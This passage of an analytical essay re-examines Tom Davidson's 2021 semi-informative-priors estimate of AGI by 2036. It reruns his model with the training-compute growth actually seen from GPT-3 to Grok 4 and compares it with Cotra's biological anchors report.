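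Davidson added the log-uniform version because his main formula can't handle an endpoint, a level of compute by which AGI is very likely to exist. The formula has a long tail, so to make AGI 90% likely within 20 orders of magnitude, it has to put more than half the probability in the first three. Under a log-uniform spread, each order of magnitude that passes without AGI makes AGI more likely in the next one, because fewer remain. At GPT-3's scale, the log-uniform spread gives the next tenfold increase in compute about a 4.4% chance of producing AGI, and the evolution anchor gives it about 4.3%. After seven or eight more orders of magnitude without AGI, the chance for the next one would be about 7% under the log-uniform spread and 3% under the evolution anchor.

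The table shows all four. The results for $100 million and $100 billion are Davidson's, and those for $1 billion follow from the same inputs.

| Method | Count starts at | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with research (X = 5) | $1 of compute in 1956 | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | $1 of compute in 1956 | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 16% | 22% |
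| Log-uniform spread | 10^21 FLOP | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | 11% | 14% | 20% |

He reports 15% for compute, an average that gives equal weight to the four methods and to the conservative and aggressive cases. The aggressive case assumes a thousand times more spending than the conservative one, but this raises the average across methods only from 11% to 20%. The choice of method matters about as much, since the log-uniform spread gives more than twice the probability that the comparison with research does at every level of spending.

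### How 15% became 8%

Davidson then had three estimates: 4% based on years, 8% based on researchers and 15% based on compute. After trying fewer virtual successes and different start dates, he lowered the compute estimate to 13% and left the others unchanged. The simple average of 4%, 8% and 13% is about 8%.

He weighted them equally because he found the arguments for and against the researcher and compute versions about equally persuasive. Those versions use more of the information that the isolated person receives, but they also need more speculative reasoning.

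The final calculation was more careful but gave nearly the same number. It assigned initial weights of 30% to each of the three versions and 10% to AGI being impossible. It then divided compute's 30% into 15% for the evolution anchor, 10% for the lifetime anchor and only 5% for the comparison with research, leaving no weight for the log-uniform spread.

These weights are meant to reflect what seemed plausible before anyone knew whether AGI would arrive by 2020. The next step is to adjust them for the fact that it didn't. Davidson explains this with a red button and a coin toss that has decided whether each press has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of the 80% setting falls from 50% to about 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%.

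He first thought this adjustment was optional, but then found that keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button never pops and a 50% chance that it pops on half of its presses. The chance of three presses without a pop must then be at least 50%, because the button never pops in the first case. But someone who keeps the weights fixed gives each press a 25% chance of a pop, and so gives three presses without a pop only a 42% chance.

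For AGI, each version loses weight according to how likely it had made AGI by 2020. Davidson's inputs give roughly the following.

| Version | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researchers | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute: compared with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |
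| Compute: lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute: evolution anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.9 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 7.4% before rounding. Davidson gives 7.5% in a table and 7.3% in a footnote, and reports 8% as his headline figure.

Adjusting the weights for failure had little effect on the total, which would have been 7.6% with the initial weights. The combined weight on compute fell only from 30% to 28%, because the lifetime anchor and the comparison with research together lost only slightly more weight than the evolution anchor gained. Most of the drop from 15% came from averaging the compute estimate with lower estimates from other versions, and with the possibility that AGI can't be built. A smaller part came from using $1 billion of spending and leaving out the log-uniform spread, which together lowered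 the compute estimate to 13%.

Compute still contributed more than half of the final probability, about 3.9 of the 7.4 percentage points. Leaving compute out and dividing its weight equally between years and researchers would have given 5.1%. The evolution anchor contributed 2.9 points, more than any other version, although it began with only 15% of the weight.

Davidson's forecast was meant to exclude the details of how anyone might build AGI, including estimates of how much computation it requires. The lifetime and evolution anchors are such estimates, yet together they held 25 of compute's 30 points of initial weight. He acknowledged that the anchors departed "somewhat from the spirit of the report" and kept them because they gave broadly similar results to his other methods. The similarity is loose, since the evolution anchor gives nearly twice the probability that the comparison with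 research does. Without the anchors, compute would have raised the estimate much less.

The range around the central estimate also depends on compute. The 1% version gives compute no weight and starts from a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. The 18% version gives compute 40% of the weight, assumes $100 billion of spending, and uses 1/100 for any calendar-year starting probability.

If Davidson gave compute too small a share, correcting that alone would raise his estimate by about five percentage points at most. With his other inputs unchanged, including the split among the compute methods and the 10% for impossibility, doubling compute's initial weight to 60% raises the estimate from 7.4% to 9.7%. Raising the weight to 90%, which leaves nothing for years or researchers, gives 12%.

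## Compare the assumed inputs with what happened from 2021 to 2026

In Davidson's $1 billion case, the largest training run had to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, from GPT-3's size in 2020 to about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2036. The $100 million case required a factor of 1.6 a year to reach 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the $100 billion case required a factor of 2.5 to reach 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest training run has actually grown about fivefold a year, a figure Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, and even the low end is well above the rate in the $100 billion case. Astral Codex Ten uses a lower figure of 3.6, which mixes past data with projections but is still above that rate.

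Most of the error came from Davidson's assumption about spending. The price of computation also fell faster than he assumed, but this made a smaller difference. His assumed growth rate for the number of AI researchers was roughly right.

### The largest runs since GPT-3

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | $4.6 million |
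| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | $40 million amortised; $78 million at rental prices |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 | $30 million amortised; $191 million at rental prices |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 2 to 5 × 10^26, judging by cost | $200 million to just under $500 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | $490 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | undisclosed; perhaps 10^27 | undisclosed |

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each have two cost figures, one amortised and one based on cloud rental prices. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated amortised costs, which cover only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up. On that measure, the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Renting the same chips from a cloud provider would have cost more. Davidson's $4.6 million for GPT-3 was a rental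 price, so the rental figures are the fairer comparison with his spending cases.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million at roughly $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on chip depreciation and electricity prices, gave the same total. But both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that this number is right. Epoch derived it from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

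The range for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Its worked example uses a cost of about $200 million, while a footnote suggests a cost slightly below Grok 4's. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, those costs correspond to 2 × 10^26 and nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even less information is available about the newest models. *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (ずんこ。, 2026), an article on a Japanese games site, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If those were H100s working at the rate implied for Grok 4, they would have performed about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are roughly 2.5 times as fast, which would bring the total to about 10^27. In a May 2026 filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, said it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus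 II data centre but did not give the size of the run.

The next table compares Davidson's assumptions for 2036 with these figures. The projected dates extend recent growth from Grok 4.

| Assumption for 2036 | Year passed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million on one run | 2023 | Gemini Ultra, at rental prices |
| 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Probably 2026 | Grok 4 was about a quarter short in 2025; GPT-6 Astra was probably larger |
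| $1 billion on one run | Probably 2026, unconfirmed | Grok 4 cost half as much in 2025, and costs have more than doubled each year |
| 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP | Not known to have been passed; 2027 on trend | 13 times Grok 4 |
| $100 billion on one run | Not passed; about 2030 on trend | About 200 times Grok 4's cost |
| 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP | Not passed; about 2030 on trend | 1,300 times Grok 4 |

What the conservative case assumed for 2036 therefore happened about ten years early. The date when model costs reach $1 billion is less certain because cost growth is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a snapshot from 2024, projected that the largest models would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Costs have since risen faster than the snapshot's estimate of two to three times a year, and Epoch now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year.

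### How much was spending, and how much was price

The computation used in the largest training run grew about 1,700-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Spending rose about 107-fold, and computation per dollar rose about 16-fold.

Davidson specified only where spending and prices would end up in 2036, but we can spread the growth evenly over the 16 years. On that path, training compute in the $1 billion case would have grown 23-fold in the first five years, with spending up 5.4-fold and computation 4.2 times cheaper. Grok 4 used about 70 times the training compute this path predicts. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for about 70% of the excess and cheaper computation for about 30%. Even the $100 billion path reaches only a seventeenth of Grok 4's training compute by 2025.

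Davidson thought very high spending would depend on earlier systems proving to be profitable investments, and customers did start paying on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending includes the cost of running models for customers, so it is far more than the cost of any one training run.

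Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall by a factor of 100 over 16 years, which means 33% more FLOP per dollar each year. The long-run rate for AI chips is about 30%, so his assumption looks about right. Since 2023 the rate has been 49%, although nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. However, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

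The sixteenfold gain in computation per dollar between GPT-3 and Grok 4 equals 73% a year, faster than any of these chip figures. Part of the difference probably comes from developers getting more work out of each chip, which chip prices don't capture, and part may come from errors in the two rough cost estimates. If the sixteenfold figure is right, computation per dollar needs to grow by only 18% a year from 2025 for Davidson's hundredfold fall in cost to happen on schedule.

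### Researchers

Davidson's assumption of 11% annual growth in AI researchers has held up best, though the evidence is as indirect as it was in 2021. The *AI Index 2025* counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or growth of 9% a year, including about 20% in the final year. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to 21,600 in 2025, or 18% a year. Submissions can grow faster than the number of researchers because people write more papers each and resubmit rejected ones.

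The leading companies have hired much faster. Judging by Epoch AI's data, headcount has grown about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold a year at Anthropic. But both companies started small, and many of their employees sell or support products instead of doing research, so these rates are weak evidence of growth in the field as a whole.

Even if the true growth rate were 18% rather than 11%, the forecast would have changed very little so far, because six years at the higher rate would make the accumulated total of researcher-years only about a tenth larger.

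### Whether the largest run is still the right measure

Developers used to publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate their models' training compute, but Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well on benchmarks as models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This method works only if good scores require a lot of training compute, and they now depend on it less than they did.

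GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. They then refine its behaviour in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

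Then researchers found methods that made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training budget. In Epoch AI's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. Applying the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more experiments and training data than OpenAI could prepare while rivals were gaining on it, so OpenAI improved a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models.

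In Davidson's compute version, GPT-5 adds no trials because it didn't beat the record for training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model for programming in early 2025, didn't beat it either. Anthropic said the model used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than rivals trained with less compute.

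Davidson could have tracked the best models instead of the largest. If the best model in late 2025 used three times GPT-4's compute, training compute has grown about 2.7-fold a year since GPT-3, which is close to his aggressive case and about half the growth rate of the largest runs. Almost all of that growth came before GPT-4. Since then the rate has been below 1.6-fold a year, slower than his conservative case. The choice of models therefore changes the size of the miss, but not its direction over the whole period.

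He himself preferred to use the total compute used in AI research, of which final training runs are a small part. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about 5% as much as OpenAI's research compute that year. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

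A small share doesn't show that the proxy understates growth, since the share might have been just as small in 2020. OpenAI's total computing capacity rose about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, or fourfold a year. The largest run grew at almost the same pace, about tenfold in the 19 months from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4. OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than its total capacity, because a rising share went to serving users. The rise in spending from $5 billion to $9 billion, combined with cheaper chips, suggests that research compute grew about 2.5-fold in 2025. For that year, the largest run seems to overstate the growth in research compute.

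Since Grok 4, the proxy may have erred the other way. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026, although computing capacity had kept growing. The largest known data centre, Colossus II, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At Grok 4's rate, the whole site could complete a run of 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, slightly above the level Davidson's $1 billion case reaches in 2036. Companies may prefer to divide such a site among many jobs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) points out that larger sites let companies run more and bigger experiments as well as bigger final runs.

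There is also no agreed rule for which compute counts toward a training run. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model arguably belongs in the smaller model's total, but Epoch AI leaves that question open. Counting it would raise the totals for efficient models like GPT-5 but would not set a new record for the largest run.

### How far training runs can grow by 2030

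In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute and about a third of the level in Davidson's $100 billion case.

A run of that size would have occupied every AI chip sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100 equivalents, for nearly seven months. The chips would have drawn more than 20 gigawatts if they needed as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's data centres did that year. The largest single sites today use around one gigawatt and take about two years to build. Faster and more efficient chips will reduce these requirements, but developers would probably still have to combine several sites or build much larger ones.

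Data center capacity has grown quickly, but more slowly than training compute. An Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer, which Epoch AI says contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. They can't extend their runs forever, because at some point they would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch expects that this source of growth could end around 2027. Unless developers then added chips faster, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about threefold, and compute would reach the level in the $100 billion case around 2031 instead of 2030.

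Money may set a limit sooner. If the FLOP a dollar buys rises by 30% to 50% a year from Grok 4's level, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost between $27 billion and $53 billion in 2030. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a longer-term compute bill of about $600 billion, and raised that to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These plans and contracts cover many years of research and customer use, and companies can revise them.

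The companies that build data centres may also be unable to keep increasing their spending. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and described even this as too little to meet demand. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they began with a small share of the world's AI chips, about 15% to 20% between them at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch AI calculates that continuing fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in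 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Even if growth slowed, the largest training runs would not fall back to Davidson's central assumption. From Grok 4's level in 2025, the largest run needs to grow by only 25% a year to reach 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2036. Chips improving at their long-run rate of 30% a year would be enough, even if nobody ever spent more on a training run than xAI spent on Grok 4. To reach the $100 billion case on time, the largest run would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year from 2025, the rate that Davidson's $1 billion case assumed from 2020.

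## Run the 2021 model again with the actual compute

By 2025 the largest training run used about 70 times the compute that Davidson's central path implies for that year. Putting realistic compute growth into his model and changing nothing else raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.4% to about 9.4%. Even fivefold growth every year until 2036, which nobody could pay for, would raise it only to 11.5%. Changing either his first-trial probability or his method for turning compute into a probability could move the result by more than the realistic correction does. These are new calculations from his published inputs.

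### The model in one line

In the version that counts years, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(299 + 64 + 16). The compute rules have the same form. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives during the next m orders of magnitude of compute is

m/(N + n + m)

Here n is the number of orders of magnitude that training runs had covered by 2020 without producing AGI. N is the number of orders of magnitude from the start of the count to the point where the rule gives even odds of AGI.

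In the comparison of compute with research, the 299 years of typical research become N = 27.4, and n = 17.7. The lifetime anchor has N = 18.2 and the same n. The evolution anchor, which starts counting much later, has N = 20 and n = 2.5.

Multiplying each rule by its weight after the failures up to 2020 gives the whole central estimate as a function of m, in percentage points:

3.4 + 4.0 × m/(45.1 + m) + 6.7 × m/(35.9 + m) + 17.6 × m/(22.5 + m)

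The 3.4 comes from the rules for years and researchers, which don't depend on compute. The next three terms are the comparison with research, the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor. The possibility that AGI can't be built has another 13% of the weight and adds nothing.

In Davidson's $1 billion case, the largest run grows by 4.34 orders of magnitude from GPT-3. The evolution anchor then gives 4.34/26.84, or 16.2%, and contributes 2.8 percentage points. The total is 7.4%, compared with 7.5% in his table. Rounding probably explains the difference. GPT-3's cost implies about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and rounding that up to 10^17 raises the growth to 4.52 orders of magnitude and the total to 7.5%.

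The same method also reproduces his published high-end estimate of 18%. It gives 17.9% with his high-end weights, first-trial probabilities and start dates, and $100 billion of spending.

### Change only the compute

Only six of the sixteen years have passed, so rerunning the model requires an assumption about the other ten. The table varies the size of the largest training run in 2036 and keeps every other input as it was in 2021. The last three rows start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

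| Path of the largest training run | FLOP in 2036 | m | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of spending, as in 2021 | 6.5 × 10^27 | 4.3 | 7.4% |
| $100 billion of spending | 6.5 × 10^29 | 6.3 | 8.8% |
| Fast growth to 2030, then slower | 6 × 10^30 | 7.3 | 9.4% |
| Fivefold a year to 2027, then threefold | 2.5 × 10^32 | 8.9 | 10.4% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 2.4 × 10^34 | 10.9 | 11.5% |

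I find the third row the most realistic. In it, the largest training run reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the size Epoch AI judged feasible, and then grows thirtyfold over six years, or about 1.8-fold a year. If the computation a dollar buys increases by 30% to 49% a year from Grok 4's level, the 2036 run would cost between $70 billion and $330 billion. That is a huge sum for one training run, but less than the industry's current annual capital spending.

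On this path the total passes 7.4% during 2031 instead of at the end of 2036. The correction therefore brings the original estimate forward by five or six years. This sounds larger than an increase of two percentage points, but it is the same change.

In the fourth row, developers can no longer lengthen their training runs after 2027, and growth drops to threefold. A run in 2036 would still cost at least $3 trillion.

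The last row is an upper bound. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year. Even if that continued, a run of 2.4 × 10^34 FLOP would cost about $300 trillion in 2036, while world output today is a little over $100 trillion. An economy that could spend that much on one training run would probably have AGI already. Chip supply is another reason to treat the row as an upper bound, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the largest training runs.

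Uncertainty about the recent growth rate of training compute hardly changes the result. Epoch AI's 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year. If the rate stays constant until 2036, the model gives an 11% chance of AGI by then at the low end of that range and 12% at the high end.

The best models of recent years were often not the largest, so the largest run may be the wrong thing to track. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply in the thread points out that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more. If the best models of 2026 did use 10^26 FLOP, that is 2.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, or growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Continuing at that rate until 2036 gives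 an m of 6.7 and an estimate of 9.1%, almost the same as in the third row.

### Why the answer moves so little

The third row ends with about 900 times as much compute as the $1 billion case, yet the estimate rises by little more than a quarter.

Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in compute, so 900 times as much compute adds about three orders of magnitude to the original 4.3, or 68% more trials. If every FLOP were a trial, the extra compute would add far more trials than all the compute before it. But, as the earlier calculations with absolute amounts showed, such a rule puts nearly all its probability in a narrow range of compute, and using it requires knowing far more about the compute requirement than the isolated person does.

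The long tail of the distribution weakens the response further, because each rule assigns a good deal of probability to AGI needing far more compute than anyone will have by 2036. With 68% more trials, the average probability across the compute rules rises by 53%, from 13.9% to 21.2%.

Those rules have only 28% of the weight, so the final average rises by much less than they do. Years and researchers contribute the same 3.4 percentage points in every row of the table. Even if the largest run in 2036 were infinitely large and each compute rule gave 100%, the central estimate would be only 32%. For the central estimate to reach the 20% that Laplace's rule gave with no information about compute, the largest run would have to grow by about 39 orders of magnitude, to about 21 orders of magnitude above the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

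Choosing different medians for the compute rules would not have helped much. Write K for N + n. Going from the $1 billion case to the third row raises a rule's probability by

7.3/(K + 7.3) − 4.34/(K + 4.34)

This difference is largest, at 13 percentage points, when K is the square root of 7.3 × 4.34, or about 5.6. A larger K spreads the probability so thinly that three extra orders of magnitude add little. With a smaller K, AGI was already likely at $1 billion of spending, so the extra compute adds less. So with one virtual success, no compute rule of this form could have moved by more than 13 points, which at 28% of the weight is less than four points in the overall forecast.

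I think the model's weak response to compute is defensible, given how little the isolated person knows. Someone who can't place AGI's compute requirement within twenty orders of magnitude has no reason to change their forecast much over a difference of three.

Davidson's treatment of the weights is harder to defend, because he adjusts them only for the absence of AGI. At the recent pace of growth, the compute rules together give AGI a higher chance each year than the rules for years and researchers do, so they lose weight when it doesn't arrive. If compute stopped growing, they would gain weight, because the other rules would still count failures. So the faster training compute grows without producing AGI, the less weight the isolated person gives to the compute rules. Even if bigger training runs were steadily making AI systems better, the isolated person wouldn't know, because the messages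 leave out what the systems can do. The person would still give the calendar-year rule more weight than all the compute rules together.

### Choices that changed the answer more than the spending forecast

The next table shows the model's output when other inputs are changed. The first column of results uses the 2021 compute forecast, and the second uses the realistic case of fast growth that slows after 2030. The decimals are only for comparison, since the inputs don't justify that much precision.

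| Version of the model | 2021 compute forecast | Realistic compute |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| Evolution anchor counted from 1956 | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| 60% initial weight on compute | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% initial weight on compute | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Evolution anchor alone | 16.2% | 24.5% |
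| Log-uniform spread alone | 19.3% | 32.4% |

The first-trial probability matters more than the spending error, even though it affects only the rules for years and researchers and the small comparison with research. Raising it from 1/300 to 1/100 adds 2.8 points with the old compute forecast, while correcting the compute forecast adds 2.1. Davidson thought people could reasonably disagree by that much about the first-trial probability, so a perfect forecast of spending would have removed less uncertainty than he had already accepted about that probability.

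The start date of the evolution anchor is another example. Counting from 1956 instead of from 10^21 FLOP, with the same median, adds about fifteen orders of magnitude of failed trials. With realistic compute, this lowers the central estimate from 9.4% to 7.0%, below the estimate he published using his own compute forecast. Changing the start date can therefore cancel the whole compute correction, even though this rule has only 15% of the initial weight.

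A late start combined with a low requirement has the opposite effect. The lifetime anchor, counted from 10^21 FLOP, gives 44% with the 2021 compute forecast and 57% with realistic compute. Davidson's decision to reject this combination affected the results much more than any assumption about spending.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Davidson reports that using half a virtual success instead of one lowers his central estimate only to 6.6%. With realistic compute, the same change gives about 8.2%.

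The log-uniform spread, which he left out of his final calculation, gives the highest figure in the table. Because it has an endpoint, each further order of magnitude of compute adds the same amount, about 4.4 percentage points. Under the other rules, each one adds less than the one before.

The last two rows of the table leave out years, researchers and the possibility that AGI can't be built, so they show how a single rule behaves and shouldn't replace the central estimate. A fairer comparison keeps the 10% chance that AGI is impossible and assigns the other 90% to the log-uniform spread. The result is 17.2% with the 2021 compute forecast and 28.9% with realistic compute.

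We can use the rerun to separate the effect of the compute forecast from that of the model's structure, but the answer depends on which we change first. Starting from 7.4%, correcting the compute adds 2.1 points, and then switching to the log-uniform version adds 19.4. If we switch first, the log-uniform version adds 9.8 points and correcting the compute adds 11.7. The same mistake about spending therefore lowers the forecast by about 2 points in the model he published and by about 12 in one that gives compute much more weight.

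Spending mattered little because he had chosen a model in which compute could have only a small effect. Someone in 2021 who gave nearly all their weight to compute and believed in an endpoint would have had much more reason to worry about the spending forecast.

His high-end estimate shows how much inputs other than compute could raise the forecast without hindsight. It combined a first-trial probability of 1/100 with later start dates, faster growth in researchers and $100 billion of spending. Replacing only the spending figure with the realistic compute path raises the estimate from 18% to 19%. Using the compute from the original $1 billion case instead lowers it to 16%. Most of the difference between 7.4% and 18% therefore came from choices other than the compute forecast.

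### Growth without AGI counts as failed trials

All the figures so far take the end of 2020 as their starting point. Someone making the forecast later also knows that several more years have passed without AGI, and the model counts every order of magnitude of compute growth in those years as a set of failures.

Davidson expected some readers to rule out AGI within five years because of what they knew about the AI systems of the day, so in 2021 he also calculated a version for them that assumes no AGI by 2025. This lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The calculation was a way to include inside-view evidence, but it also gives the estimate his model would have produced at the end of 2025 if inputs had grown as he expected.

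If compute had grown evenly along the $1 billion path, the largest training run would have covered 1.4 of the path's 4.3 orders of magnitude by the end of 2025, and the formula would give 5.0% for the remaining eleven years, close to his 4.6%. It would give 4.6% if the path covered 1.8 orders of magnitude in the first five years, so he may have assumed somewhat faster early growth, though his report gives no year-by-year figures.

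The largest run had actually covered 3.2 orders of magnitude by then. The next table starts from Grok 4, on the assumption that AGI, as he defined it, had not arrived by the end of 2025.

| Largest run in 2036 | Estimate from the end of 2020 | Estimate from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the level in the $1 billion case | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 6 × 10^30 FLOP, fast growth that slows after 2030 | 9.4% | 5.5% |
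| 2.4 × 10^34 FLOP, fivefold a year throughout | 11.5% | 7.7% |

In the realistic case, the model gives a 5.5% probability of AGI from 2026 to 2036, less than one percentage point above the 4.6% he calculated with far too little compute. The difference is small because the extra growth in compute raises the probability by adding future trials but lowers it by adding past failures.

Faster compute growth in the past raises the estimated chance of AGI only if it also leads a forecaster to expect a higher endpoint. Suppose a forecaster expects the largest training run in 2036 to use 6 × 10^30 FLOP. If compute had followed the slow path until 2025, most of the growth would still be ahead, and they would put the chance of AGI in the remaining years at 7.1%. But training runs have already covered 3.2 of the 7.3 orders of magnitude, so more trials have failed and fewer remain. With the same endpoint,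 the estimate drops to 5.5%.

The same failures affect the forecast differently under the log-uniform spread. Under the evolution anchor, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI falls from 4.3% at GPT-3's level to 3.7% at Grok 4's. Under the log-uniform spread, it rises from 4.4% to 5.2%. In the realistic case, the chance of AGI from 2026 to 2036 is 14% under the evolution anchor alone and 21% under the log-uniform spread. People who agree about every training run so far can therefore disagree about whether the absence of AGI makes the next run more or less likely to produce it.

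On the original compute path, the 2021 model's chance of AGI by the end of 2026 was 3.0%. With the actual growth of compute up to Grok 4, it would have been 4.4%, or 4.6% if the largest training run of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP. If we instead take the best models' compute to be 10^26 FLOP, the chance is 3.8%. The highest figure, 5.0%, comes from multiplying GPT-3's compute by about 10,000, which is the growth since 2020 in Epoch AI's trend for the five largest models.

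With a perfect forecast of compute, the central model would therefore have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at 5% at most. The version with 90% of its weight on the log-uniform spread would have put it at about 14%, assuming a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Of the compute rules he considered, only the lifetime anchor with a late start comes close to even odds, at 39%.

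## Separate the compute error from other errors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report made compute the main input to its forecast, unlike Davidson's prior, yet its median date for transformative AI was still about 2050. Her largest mistake was to expect slow algorithmic progress, which made that date at least a decade later. Both she and Davidson based their figures for algorithmic progress on the same study of image classifiers. In Davidson's model, the mistake instead made AGI by 2036 look slightly more likely.

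### A forecast driven by compute

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's visual guide to her report divides the method into two steps. First she estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Then she forecast how soon bigger budgets, cheaper computation and better algorithms would make the training affordable.

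For the first step she weighed six guesses, and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of brain activity | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
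| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It ranges from seconds in the short case to years in the long one. Cotra's figure for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times Davidson's, partly because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

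These guesses span thirteen orders of magnitude, but the extremes roughly cancel. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the guess based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

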